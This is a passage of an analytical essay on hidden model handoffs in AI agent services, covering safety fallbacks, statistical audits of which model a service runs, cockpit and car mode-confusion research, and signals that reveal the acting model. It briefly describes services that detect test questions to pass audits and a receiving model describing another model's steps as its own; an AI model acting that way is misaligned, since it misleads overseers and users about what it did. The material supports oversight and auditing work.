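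Hidden handoffs can also mislead researchers, who may record the effect of a safeguard as a property of the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, although the two have the same weights. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard had handed the rest of the trajectory to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published that rate next to the score, which gives readers a likely explanation for the gap. Without it, they would probably conclude that Fable 5 was a weaker model.

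The critics objected for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion", according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

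In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, and considered only the concealment a serious mistake. Willison, by contrast, welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Making the safeguard visible therefore settled only part of the dispute. The original tradeoff also remains, because an honest user and someone probing the safeguard get the same notice. A service can leave out details such as the exact reason for the block, but knowing that a block occurred helps both of them.

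The case for a notice looks stronger for agent runs than for chat. Often nobody reads the individual steps as they happen, so a person is less likely to catch a weak answer before the agent builds on it. A hidden safeguard also makes answers harder to trust for users whose requests never trigger it. Anyone who used Fable 5 to work on language models in its first days had some reason to distrust a poor answer, even if the model had just made a mistake.

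### How outsiders test which model is running

In February, the subscriber could identify GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's servers reported its name. If a service reports the wrong name, outsiders have little evidence of which model ran besides the outputs.

One answer proves very little, because language models choose words partly at random and different models often write similar text. Auditors therefore send the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model that they trust. They then test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025):

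```
MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]
```

Here P is the distribution of answers from the trusted copy and Q is the distribution from the service. Answers x and x′ come from the trusted copy, and y and y′ come from the service. The function k scores how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sources are the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the result is zero. A value computed from real samples will still vary around zero by chance, so the auditor reports a difference only if the value is larger than chance would normally produce.

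With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (median power was 77.4 percent across a range of altered models). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights.

This does not show that eleven services had swapped the model. The test also responds when a service stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, uses different settings or has a software fault. It would respond to steering or a modified prompt too, but it would not show which of these causes was responsible.

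Model swaps are harder to detect when a service deliberately hides them. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), examined services that substitute a lower-precision version of the same model, swap models for only a random share of requests, or recognise test questions and answer those with the proper model. Tests based on text alone did poorly against these tactics. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word works better, but many services don't release those probabilities.

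*Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to commercial models and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The researchers audited three of the resellers, and almost 46 percent of the checks of model identity failed. These were third parties selling access under well-known names, so the result is not evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's own services.

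Safety fallback is much harder to detect than a reseller's permanent substitution because it affects only some requests. If a service sends a random share q of its requests to a second model, the answers come from a mixture of the two models, and the squared discrepancy from the requested model is q² times its value for a complete swap. The number of answers needed to detect the second model therefore grows roughly as 1/q². At a share of 10 percent, an auditor would need about 100 times as many answers as for a complete swap. At 0.03 percent, the share of traffic that Anthropic gave for its invisible safeguard, the auditor would need about 11 million times as many.

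Real fallbacks depend on the content of the request, and at OpenAI in February they often depended on the account too. An audit that uses everyday prompts from an unflagged account could therefore find no difference, even while another customer's agent was running on a different model. Even a perfect audit would describe only the service's general behaviour, but someone investigating a failed run wants to know which model wrote a particular step.

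Auditors also need a trusted copy of the model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Gao and colleagues could run their own. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex or Fable 5. Outsiders can compare a reseller with the maker's own API, or the same API on two dates, but they have no independent copy to check the maker's service against.

Cai and colleagues discuss a hardware approach in which a protected area of the processor produces a signed proof of which software and model it has loaded. For safety fallback, the service would have to send such a proof with each response, because the model can change between steps. Without one, a developer who sees `claude-opus-4-8` in a response field has to trust Anthropic that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

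## Mode confusion: what the term means and what cockpit research found

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a system is in one mode but it is actually in another. Psychologists and aviation researchers studied this mistake decades before language model agents existed. Losing track of which model is acting in an agent run is a similar mistake.

### Modes, from text editors to autopilots

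A mode is a state in which a system handles the same input differently than it would in another state. Caps lock is a familiar example. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a riskier one, an airliner that interprets the pilots' descent setting as either a vertical speed, such as 2,500 feet per minute, or an angle, such as 2.5 degrees, depending on the mode. The two appear on the same display and look almost the same.

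The term "mode error" comes from text editors that had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. In a mode error, a person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right if the judgement had been correct. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then could not undo the damage. Norman also listed aircraft autopilots among the devices prone to mode errors.

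The user of that editor chose a sensible action and typed it correctly. Only their belief about the editor was wrong, so checking their typing would not have revealed the mistake.

In a 1995 journal paper, Sarter and Woods added the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do. The supervisor has to know which mode the system is in, how it behaves in that mode, and what will cause the mode to change.

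*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) distinguishes knowing which modes a car has from knowing which one is active. The same distinction applies to handoffs. A programmer may know that Claude Code can switch models but not notice that it just has, which is mode confusion in the strict sense. Another may see the new model's name on the screen but not know how that model differs from the old one. This programmer knows which model is active but still lacks mode awareness. Some papers, including *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), use "mode confusion" for both problems.

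### When the mode changes without a command

The devices in the early research on mode errors, such as word processors, reacted only to their users. Someone who lost track of the mode could do damage only by typing, and usually saw the result soon afterwards.

Cockpit automation can also change mode without a command at that moment. This is called an indirect mode transition. It can happen when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the pilot selected earlier, or when the system protects the aircraft from an unsafe state. In the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot can select a fixed rate of climb. If the climb is too steep to keep a safe airspeed, the system switches to another mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

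Automation of this kind can also carry out long sequences of actions on its own. An operator who is wrong about the mode can therefore cause harm by not seeing the need to step in, which Sarter and Woods call an error of omission. This error is more likely in an agent run, where the person supervising may not type anything for an hour.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that such surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

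- The automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The operator's understanding of how it works has gaps.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews generally noticed a problem from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences, but a crew that notices so late may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint from pilots as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

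### The crash at Bangalore

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. By Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot had put the aircraft into open descent mode without realising it. In this mode the engines go to idle, and the automation holds the selected speed by pitching the nose up or down. It also ignores altitude limits the crew has programmed. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending much too fast.

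A pilot could enter open descent deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob had the same effect if the aircraft was in expedite mode. A third way of entering open descent contributed to the crash. Selecting a lower altitude started it without a pull on either knob, but only if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude.

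Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was inside the band. A pilot who expected no mode change had little reason to watch the mode display closely, and so may have missed the new indication. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Any account of what the pilot believed is a reconstruction. If that reconstruction is right, the pilot overlooked the change even though the cockpit had a display for it. Users who aren't expecting a handoff could likewise overlook one, even if the service announces every handoff.

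### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. They asked about the Flight Management System, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Of the 135 pilots who replied, 67 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

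Experience with glass cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials, seemed to help. Of the pilots new to them, 54 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11 percent of the 19 pilots who had flown one before. All these shares may be too high, because only 15 percent of the pilots surveyed replied, and those with problems to report had more reason to reply.

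Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Another 54 described trouble entering data, and many of these problems arose because three slightly different versions of the software were in use. An entry formatted for one version could fail on another, and the only explanation was the message "Invalid Entry". In some cases the resulting delay contributed to the aircraft leaving its assigned altitude. This may be the closest cockpit parallel to a change of model, because the pilots' task stayed the same while the software varied.

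The researchers also watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the same aircraft. The crews learned the basic operations quickly, but keeping track of uncommanded mode changes was still among their most frequent problems in the later sessions.

They then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their 737-300 training. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as second pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions at quiet moments.

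Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The results were much worse where a pilot had to know what the automation was doing or would do next:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 included the necessary step of disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
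| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Activate a mode after entering new targets for it | 5 of the 6 trainees and 2 of the 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once |

The result for the aborted takeoff is the most worrying. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Thirteen pilots did not understand this, and three others understood it but didn't think of it when describing what they would do.

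The simulator also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed this only by removing two indications. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display (Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly). People easily miss a cue that consists of something disappearing. A return from the fallback model to the requested model is similarly easy to miss, because the API response then contains no fallback block.

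Some of the pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this", one commented after the flight. Surveys may therefore underestimate how often people misunderstand the automation they use.

Twenty volunteers are too few to estimate rates precisely. Sarter and Woods also designed the simulated flight around known trouble spots, so the figures don't describe an average flight. The survey, the training sessions and the simulator gave consistent results, which is better evidence than any single percentage.

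### Mode confusion in partly automated cars

Many new cars have several levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car signals them to. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road even though Level 2 requires it.

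Kim and colleagues put 16 drivers in a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes each. The drivers could use manual control or Level 2 or Level 3 automation, which a hidden driver in the back seat simulated. Cameras recorded what they did, and the drivers thought aloud and gave interviews afterwards. Some switched off Level 2 by accident. Some were unsure which mode the car was in after they left Level 3, and some were wrong about the current mode. The study shows that these errors happen on real roads, but it had too few drivers to show how common they are.

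*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi and colleagues, 2025) reports mode confusion with both displays its drivers tried, which suggests that a better display would not solve the whole problem. The paper shares authors with the one by Kim and colleagues, and the set-up and number of drivers match. The two papers probably describe the same drives, so neither independently confirms the other.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 controlled comparison by Feldhütter and colleagues, in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between two levels of automation than when it had only one.

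In the largest recent study, *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that, according to a catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of the owners, 17.1 percent believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent believed it had no lane-keeping assistance. The catalogue may be wrong about a few cars, but it is unlikely to be wrong about so many. Owners who don't know that their car has a function cannot keep track of whether it is active.

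Drivers who know their own car well can still misjudge how another make will behave. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. At the time of the study, the systems from Ford and Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but those from Tesla and General Motors did not. A driver who changed from a Ford to a Tesla could make their usual small correction and lose lane centring.

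Researchers also have no standard way to measure mode awareness. Many infer it from behaviour, but behaviour can be ambiguous. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who answers a text message at Level 2. The driver may believe the car is at Level 3, or may know the mode and take the risk. A confused driver can also do the right thing by chance. The same ambiguity would affect a study of handoffs, because a programmer who approves a weak edit may be wrong about which model made it or may be in a hurry.

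Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, as the driving-simulator study *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) does. It examines automation that fails without warning, which resembles a hidden handoff more closely than a takeover request does. Each driver experienced six such failures in one drive. The simulator registered a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10 percent of its travel. The driver then answered ten questions about the situation and rated their trust and sense of safety. The questions are necessary because the danger was visible in three of the six events, so a driver could brake for it without realising that the automation had failed.

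### Is the acting model a mode?

Unlike an autopilot's modes, the acting model was not designed as a mode, so the research above applies to it only if two conditions are met. The system must handle the same input differently depending on which model is acting, and the right human action must also depend on which model is acting.

A single model's answers to the same input vary from one try to the next, so it would pass a careless version of the test on inputs. As in an audit of a commercial service, two models' answers must differ from each other by more than each model's own answers vary. The test on human action excludes irrelevant states, such as the choice of server, that would otherwise count as modes.

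The clearest case comes from Anthropic's fallback rules. A biology flag switches a run from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, but if Opus 5 is already running, the flag ends the turn. Someone who wants to leave a run unattended overnight should therefore prepare differently depending on which model is running. If it is Opus 5, for example, they could remove the biology files from the task.

Differences in ability are less clear-cut, but they matter in more runs. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the handoffs explain the whole gap, they lowered the success rate in those trials by about 18 points (3.7 divided by 0.209). This estimate is rough because chance could account for part of the gap. But a programmer who reasonably approves Fable 5.1's edits after a quick look may need to read Opus 4.8's line by line. If they only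 glance at an edit by Opus 4.8 because they believe Fable 5.1 wrote it, they make a mode error.

On these criteria, a safety fallback in the middle of a run is an indirect mode transition. The content of a file triggers it, much as reaching a selected altitude triggers a mode change in an autopilot. A hidden fallback also meets at least two of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise, because the user neither commands the switch nor gets feedback about it. The remaining condition probably holds for many users too, since they wouldn't know the fallback rules without studying the documentation.

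In some cases it is harder to decide whether the acting model is a mode. Suppose an agent only has to rename a variable in forty files, and both models would do so correctly almost every time. The acting model makes no difference to that task, so it is not a mode. But if a test fails at step 30, the agent has to find out why, and the models may differ a great deal in how they do that. At Bangalore, the 200-foot band made no difference until the pilot selected a lower altitude. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the models would differ on any input the run is likely to bring, including inputs that haven't come up yet.

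A mode can also change while the model stays the same. An orchestrator might tell Opus 4.8 in one run to ask before it deletes anything, and in another to delete files freely. If a user then says "tidy up this folder", the model asks first in one run and empties the folder without asking in the other, because its standing instructions are part of the mode. Fable 5's first safeguard for frontier LLM development also changed the mode, since it altered the answers under the same model name. A supervisor who knows which model is acting can therefore still be confused about the rest of the mode.

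Whether a state counts as a mode depends on the operator's job, just as whether a handoff is hidden depends on the observer. Suppose the receiving model's answers are indistinguishable from the sending model's, but each call costs twice as much. The swap is a change of mode for a colleague who has to stop runs at a spending limit, but not for a programmer who checks the code, because the programmer has no reason to act differently.

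The acting model resembles an autopilot mode more than most other influences on an agent's behaviour do, even if almost anything could arguably count as a mode by these standards. It changes at a definite point, often stays the same for many steps, and has a name available to the service. The length of the trajectory also affects how a model handles the next message, but it changes gradually, and no particular step marks the start of a new state.

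### Where the comparison with cockpits fails

The cockpit studies are a better guide to why people lose track of a mode than to how often users of AI agents will do so or how much harm will follow. One reason is that engineers specify what each autopilot mode does, so a pilot who knows that the aircraft is in open descent can work out that the engines will go to idle. A user who knows that the model is Opus 4.8 can form expectations about its average performance, such as its score on a benchmark, but can't work out from the name what it will do with the next file. A correct model label therefore removes mode confusion in the strict sense, but it gives a user less mode awareness than a mode label gives a pilot who has learned the modes.

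The number of possible states is also less settled than in a cockpit. Pilots of a glass cockpit had at least five ways to change altitude, but a manual can list them all. Anthropic changed some of its fallback models within half a year, and developers can name their own, so what a user learned about the rules could be wrong six months later.

Pilots are also far better trained than users of coding agents, who can start one without any instruction. Pilots who moved to the 737-300 had classroom lessons, simulator sessions and a four-hour simulator check. If 13 of 20 pilots misunderstood the autothrottle, most users probably don't understand safety fallback. Car owners are probably a closer comparison, since they too can use their automation without formal training.

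The biggest difference is the time available. The crew at Bangalore had ten seconds. A programmer who learns after three hours that a weaker model wrote the code can usually run more tests, review the edits or restore an earlier version. Confusion about which model is acting is therefore usually much less dangerous than confusion about an autopilot, unless the model has done something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting data without a backup.

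But the slower pace also makes the confusion harder to discover. Pilots could notice a problem from the aircraft's behaviour, because they knew which altitude it should be at. An agent's work often has no such number to check against. If the receiving model misunderstands what a column in a sales table means, its code may still run without errors and its summary may read well. People may discover the mistake only when they compare the sales figures with the accounts.

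## A test for whether the acting model can be known

Training can make an operator more attentive, but it can't help if the display doesn't show enough to identify the mode. Engineers can look for this fault before anyone uses a system. They list the system's possible states, work out what the display shows in each, and check whether any states the operator needs to tell apart look the same.

### A cruise control with two states that look alike

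Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, used this approach to explain an incident from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about 10 miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control accelerated it, and he lost control as it sped into the intersection, where there were no other cars at the time.

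The paper divides control of the car's speed into five levels:

| Level | State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Driver |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored, after the driver has braked | Driver |
| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal | Driver |
| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control |

Degani was at level 4. If a driver releases the pedal at level 2, the car keeps slowing down. At level 4, it slows only to the set speed, and then the system moves to level 5. The move from level 4 to level 5 is the system's only indirect mode transition, since every other change of level directly follows a driver's action.

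The control switches are in the same position at levels 2 and 4, so even a driver who knew every level and every rule for moving between them could not tell from the controls what the car would do next. Degani could have avoided the incident by remembering what he had done 10 miles earlier, but the paper requires the display alone to be enough to track the system's state.

That is a strict rule for a short drive, because drivers remember some of what they have done. It is easier to justify for an agent run, because a programmer who comes back after two hours can't remember steps they never saw.

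Dix (1991), in *PIEs*, a chapter on mathematical models of interactive systems, had already described this as the "gone for a cup of tea" problem. Someone returns to a computer, has forgotten what they typed, and has to work out from the screen what will happen next. Dix defined an ambiguous display *e* as follows:

```
There are command sequences p, q and r such that
I(p) = e = I(q)   and   I(pr) ≠ I(qr)
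```

Here I(p) is what the user sees after entering the commands p, and pr means p followed by r. A pocket calculator shows 4 after someone types either 3 + 4 or only 4. Pressing the equals key then gives 7 in the first case and 4 in the second.

An ambiguous display isn't always a fault. A word processor can't fit a long document on one screen, but the user can scroll through it. Dix used the term "strategy" for such a plan to find out more, and proved that for some systems no strategy reveals everything that affects later behaviour. Opening a log may likewise be a strategy for an agent's user, if the log contains the name of the acting model.

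### Comparing the machine with the user's model of it

Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann later developed a general method. The analyst describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then describes the user's model of the machine in the same way, perhaps from the manual. The analyst also records what the display shows and which states the user must tell apart to do the task, then runs both descriptions through the same events and looks for points where they diverge. A divergence means that the display leaves out something the user needs, or that the user's model is wrong.

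In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) reports that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot then in use whose design could prevent pilots from predicting what certain actions would do. Rushby automated this kind of analysis with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a described system can reach.

His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain armed the function that makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a mode for levelling off and disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and nothing now limited the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned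 altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm". It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its vertical mode and whether the function was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected the aircraft to level off. The program then checked whether the pilot's expectation was correct in every reachable state:

```
pilot expects levelling off  =  function is armed
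                                OR autopilot is in levelling-off mode
```

The program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain. Two other researchers had proposed a repair for this fault, but when Rushby added it, the program found a different mismatch. He corrected that, and the program found another. After one more correction, it explored all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the result demonstrates the method but does not establish that any aircraft is safe.

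Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, with a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. The program found many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when the function was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's expectation was now correct after each action, so the pilot no longer had to remember whether the function was armed.

Seven states are few enough to check by hand, but the approach also works on more realistic systems. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes how researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Although their analysis was partial, they found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored.

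### The condition for an agent run

The acting model can be known from the display if no two reachable states with different acting models produce the same display. In symbols:

```
For all reachable states s and t:
if D(s) = D(t), then M(s) = M(t)
```

D(s) is everything the observer sees in state s, and M(s) is the model, or the sequence of models, that wrote the output. A run passes the test if any two states that look the same to the observer also have the same acting model. One exception is enough to fail the test, even if it rarely occurs. Each observer has a different display, so a run can pass the test for the orchestrator and fail it for the programmer.

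The following six-turn run is invented, but its signals follow Anthropic's documentation for streamed responses. The orchestrator requests Fable 5.1 with a fallback setting, and the fallback model is Opus 4.8. Four observers try to work out who wrote each turn:

- One reads only the model name in the orchestrator's settings.
- One reads the name in the stream's opening event.
- One watches for fallback blocks, and assumes that Fable 5.1 wrote any turn without one.
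- One reads the final `model` field and the list of attempts, including the token counts.

| Turn | Acting model | Configured name | Opening event | Fallback blocks | Model field and attempt list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested model answers | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 2. Block before output | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 (wrong) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
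| 3. Sticky turn | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 (wrong) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 (wrong) | Opus 4.8 |
| 4. Sticky turn | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 (wrong) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 (wrong) | Opus 4.8 |
| 5. Requested model is tried again and answers | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 6. Block in mid-stream | Fable 5.1, then Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 only (wrong) | Fable 5.1 only (wrong) | Fable 5.1, then Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1, then Opus 4.8 |

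An observer who sees only the configured model name can only guess which model is acting, because that name is the same at every turn. A programmer is in this position when the interface shows the chosen model at the top of the window and never updates it.

The opening event is misleading only at turn 6, which starts exactly like turns 1 and 5 but has a fallback block in the middle of the message.

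The observer who watches for fallback blocks is wrong at both sticky turns. An observer who remembers the last block and assumes that Opus 4.8 is still acting is right at turns 3 and 4 but wrong at turn 5, because the return to Fable 5.1 produces no block. Since the API may retry the requested model at any time, even an observer who remembers every earlier block cannot distinguish turn 3 from turn 5. In this respect the blocks are a worse display than Degani's cruise control, where a good memory would have been enough. The observer can tell the two turns apart by reading the model name in the opening event.

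The two mistakes would not be equally common in a real run. Sticky routing can last for dozens of steps, and an observer who looks only for blocks gets the acting model wrong in all of them. An observer who reads only the opening events gets it wrong for at most part of the step with the block.

The name in the opening event shows which model is currently acting, so someone who missed the change recorded in a fallback block can still tell. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends both a clear notice when the mode changes and a permanently visible indication of the current mode.

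### Which signals are enough

The attempt list gives the right answer at all six turns, but only if the observer checks the token counts as well as the model names. The `model` field isn't enough at turn 6, because in a stream it arrives with the opening event and names Fable 5.1. The attempt list names both models at turns 2 and 6, but the token counts show that Fable 5.1 produced no output at turn 2 and some at turn 6.

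Adding one more state breaks this rule. If a classifier blocks Fable 5.1 halfway through an answer in a non-streaming call, Opus 4.8 writes the whole message. The attempt list can look the same as the one for turn 6 because it includes Fable 5.1's discarded tokens. However, the fallback block comes first in the non-streaming message and partway through the message at turn 6. An orchestrator that uses both streaming and non-streaming calls should therefore store the block's position along with the attempt list.

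An observer can also identify the acting model at all six turns by combining the opening event with the fallback blocks, because each resolves the other's ambiguity. The orchestrator receives both while the message is still arriving, whereas the attempt list comes only near the end. To warn a user about a handoff as it happens, an orchestrator would need the earlier signals.

An orchestrator can also force a known state instead of reading the current one. A driver who isn't sure what the cruise control will do can switch it off, which returns the system to level 1 from any other level. The nearest equivalent for an orchestrator is to leave out the fallback setting. Sticky routing applies only to requests that include that setting, so the requested model should then either answer or refuse. This removes the uncertainty about which model acted, but a false-positive refusal can stop the run.

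### Why writing style is a poor substitute

Someone without access to these fields might try to recognise the model from its writing, but a mid-conversation handoff makes this harder because the receiving model tends to imitate the earlier text.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, measured this with detectors trained to identify models from their text. In the main test, one model wrote the first four answers of a conversation and a cheaper one wrote the fifth. The detector was set to misjudge only about 5 to 10 percent of genuine answers. It recognised 87 percent of Haiku 5.5's answers as not coming from Sonnet 5.5 when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54 percent when Haiku had taken over from Sonnet. The same comparison for a DeepSeek model gave 97 and 72 percent.

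The style of the earlier answers appears to be the cause. When a third model reworded those answers, the receiving model imitated Sonnet or the other original model much less. Training the detector on examples of handoffs raised its success with Haiku only from 54 to 62 percent.

The effect is weaker for some models. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 97 to 94 percent. Tian studied ordinary conversations, not agent runs, and did not test any of Anthropic's fallback pairs. Still, the results make it hard to justify treating style as a display of the acting model. In terms of the condition above, two states with different acting models often produce text that looks as if it came from the same model.

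Tian's own solution is to send the same conversation to the genuine model several times and check whether the suspect answer stands out. Over four turns, with four comparison answers for each, this detected 81 percent of substitutions. On a single turn, with four comparison answers and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it can detect at most 25 percent. The test may therefore reveal that a service swaps models, but it will seldom identify the model behind a particular step.

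### Attention, workload and what comes next

A display can pass the test even if nobody looks at it. Rushby acknowledged that his method does not cover excessive demands on an operator's attention or difficulty in recalling the right model of the system. These omissions matter in practice. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing researchers found pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on the main display, although a green box briefly highlighted each one. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

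Workload is a more basic obstacle in agent runs. A person could check the fields for six turns, but hardly for 300, and certainly not while three subagents are producing their own responses. Software can easily check them, but the programmer then depends on what the orchestrator displays, so a developer has to apply the test again to that display. An interface fails the test if it reads every attempt list correctly but shows only the models' text.

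The test also doesn't measure what the observer understands. A display that only names the acting model can pass, although *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends that a display also show how the current mode works and what will end it.

Model checking could help find outdated knowledge. Rushby suggested checking a pilot's model of one aircraft against the actual behaviour of another to identify what retraining should cover. Developers could do the same with successive versions of the fallback rules.

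Finally, the condition covers only the turn that has just happened. It is weaker than the standard Andre and Degani applied to the cruise control, which required that the driver be able to predict what the car would do. Before turn 5 of the invented run, an observer who had read every field would know that Opus 4.8 wrote turn 4, but could not tell whether the API was about to try Fable 5.1 again.

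## Whether the receiving model knows that it has taken over

The receiving model also observes the run, but only through the text that the orchestrator and the API send it. In the invented repair of the date function, Opus 4.8 described Fable 5.1's steps as its own in its closing message. A real receiving model could easily do the same, because the text need not show which model took the earlier steps.

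### Authorship in the context window

A language model's only record of its past outputs is the text it reads. Software lays out that text in a chat template, a fixed format that puts a role label before each message: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Because the label doesn't identify which model wrote a message, after a handoff the receiving model sees the sending model's turns under the same label as its own.

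Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured how much this label matters. They gave 25 open-weight models 150 short, neutral texts that the models had not written. Each text appeared unchanged in an assistant, a user and a system message. In 13 models, the internal activity for the assistant version stood apart from the other two. Seven of these 13 also tended to answer "you" when asked who wrote the assistant message. Qwen3.8-27B gave that answer a probability of 0.77 for text under the assistant label, and at most 0.07 for the same text under the other labels.

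The internal activity that marks a message as the model's own can affect what the model does even if nobody asks who wrote the message. In a number-guessing game, an earlier message said that its writer had picked the secret number, so the model's correct move depended on whether it had written that message. The researchers altered a few components of that internal activity. In every version of the game they analysed, at least one of these edits shifted the role the model took in the direction they had predicted.

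Formatting also affects whether a model claims an earlier message as its own. When Li and colleagues removed an empty reasoning block from the earlier assistant message, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would claim the message in its non-reasoning mode fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A receiving model might therefore be less likely to claim the earlier steps if the sending model's reasoning is lost, but the experiment didn't involve a handoff.

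### What the receiving model is told

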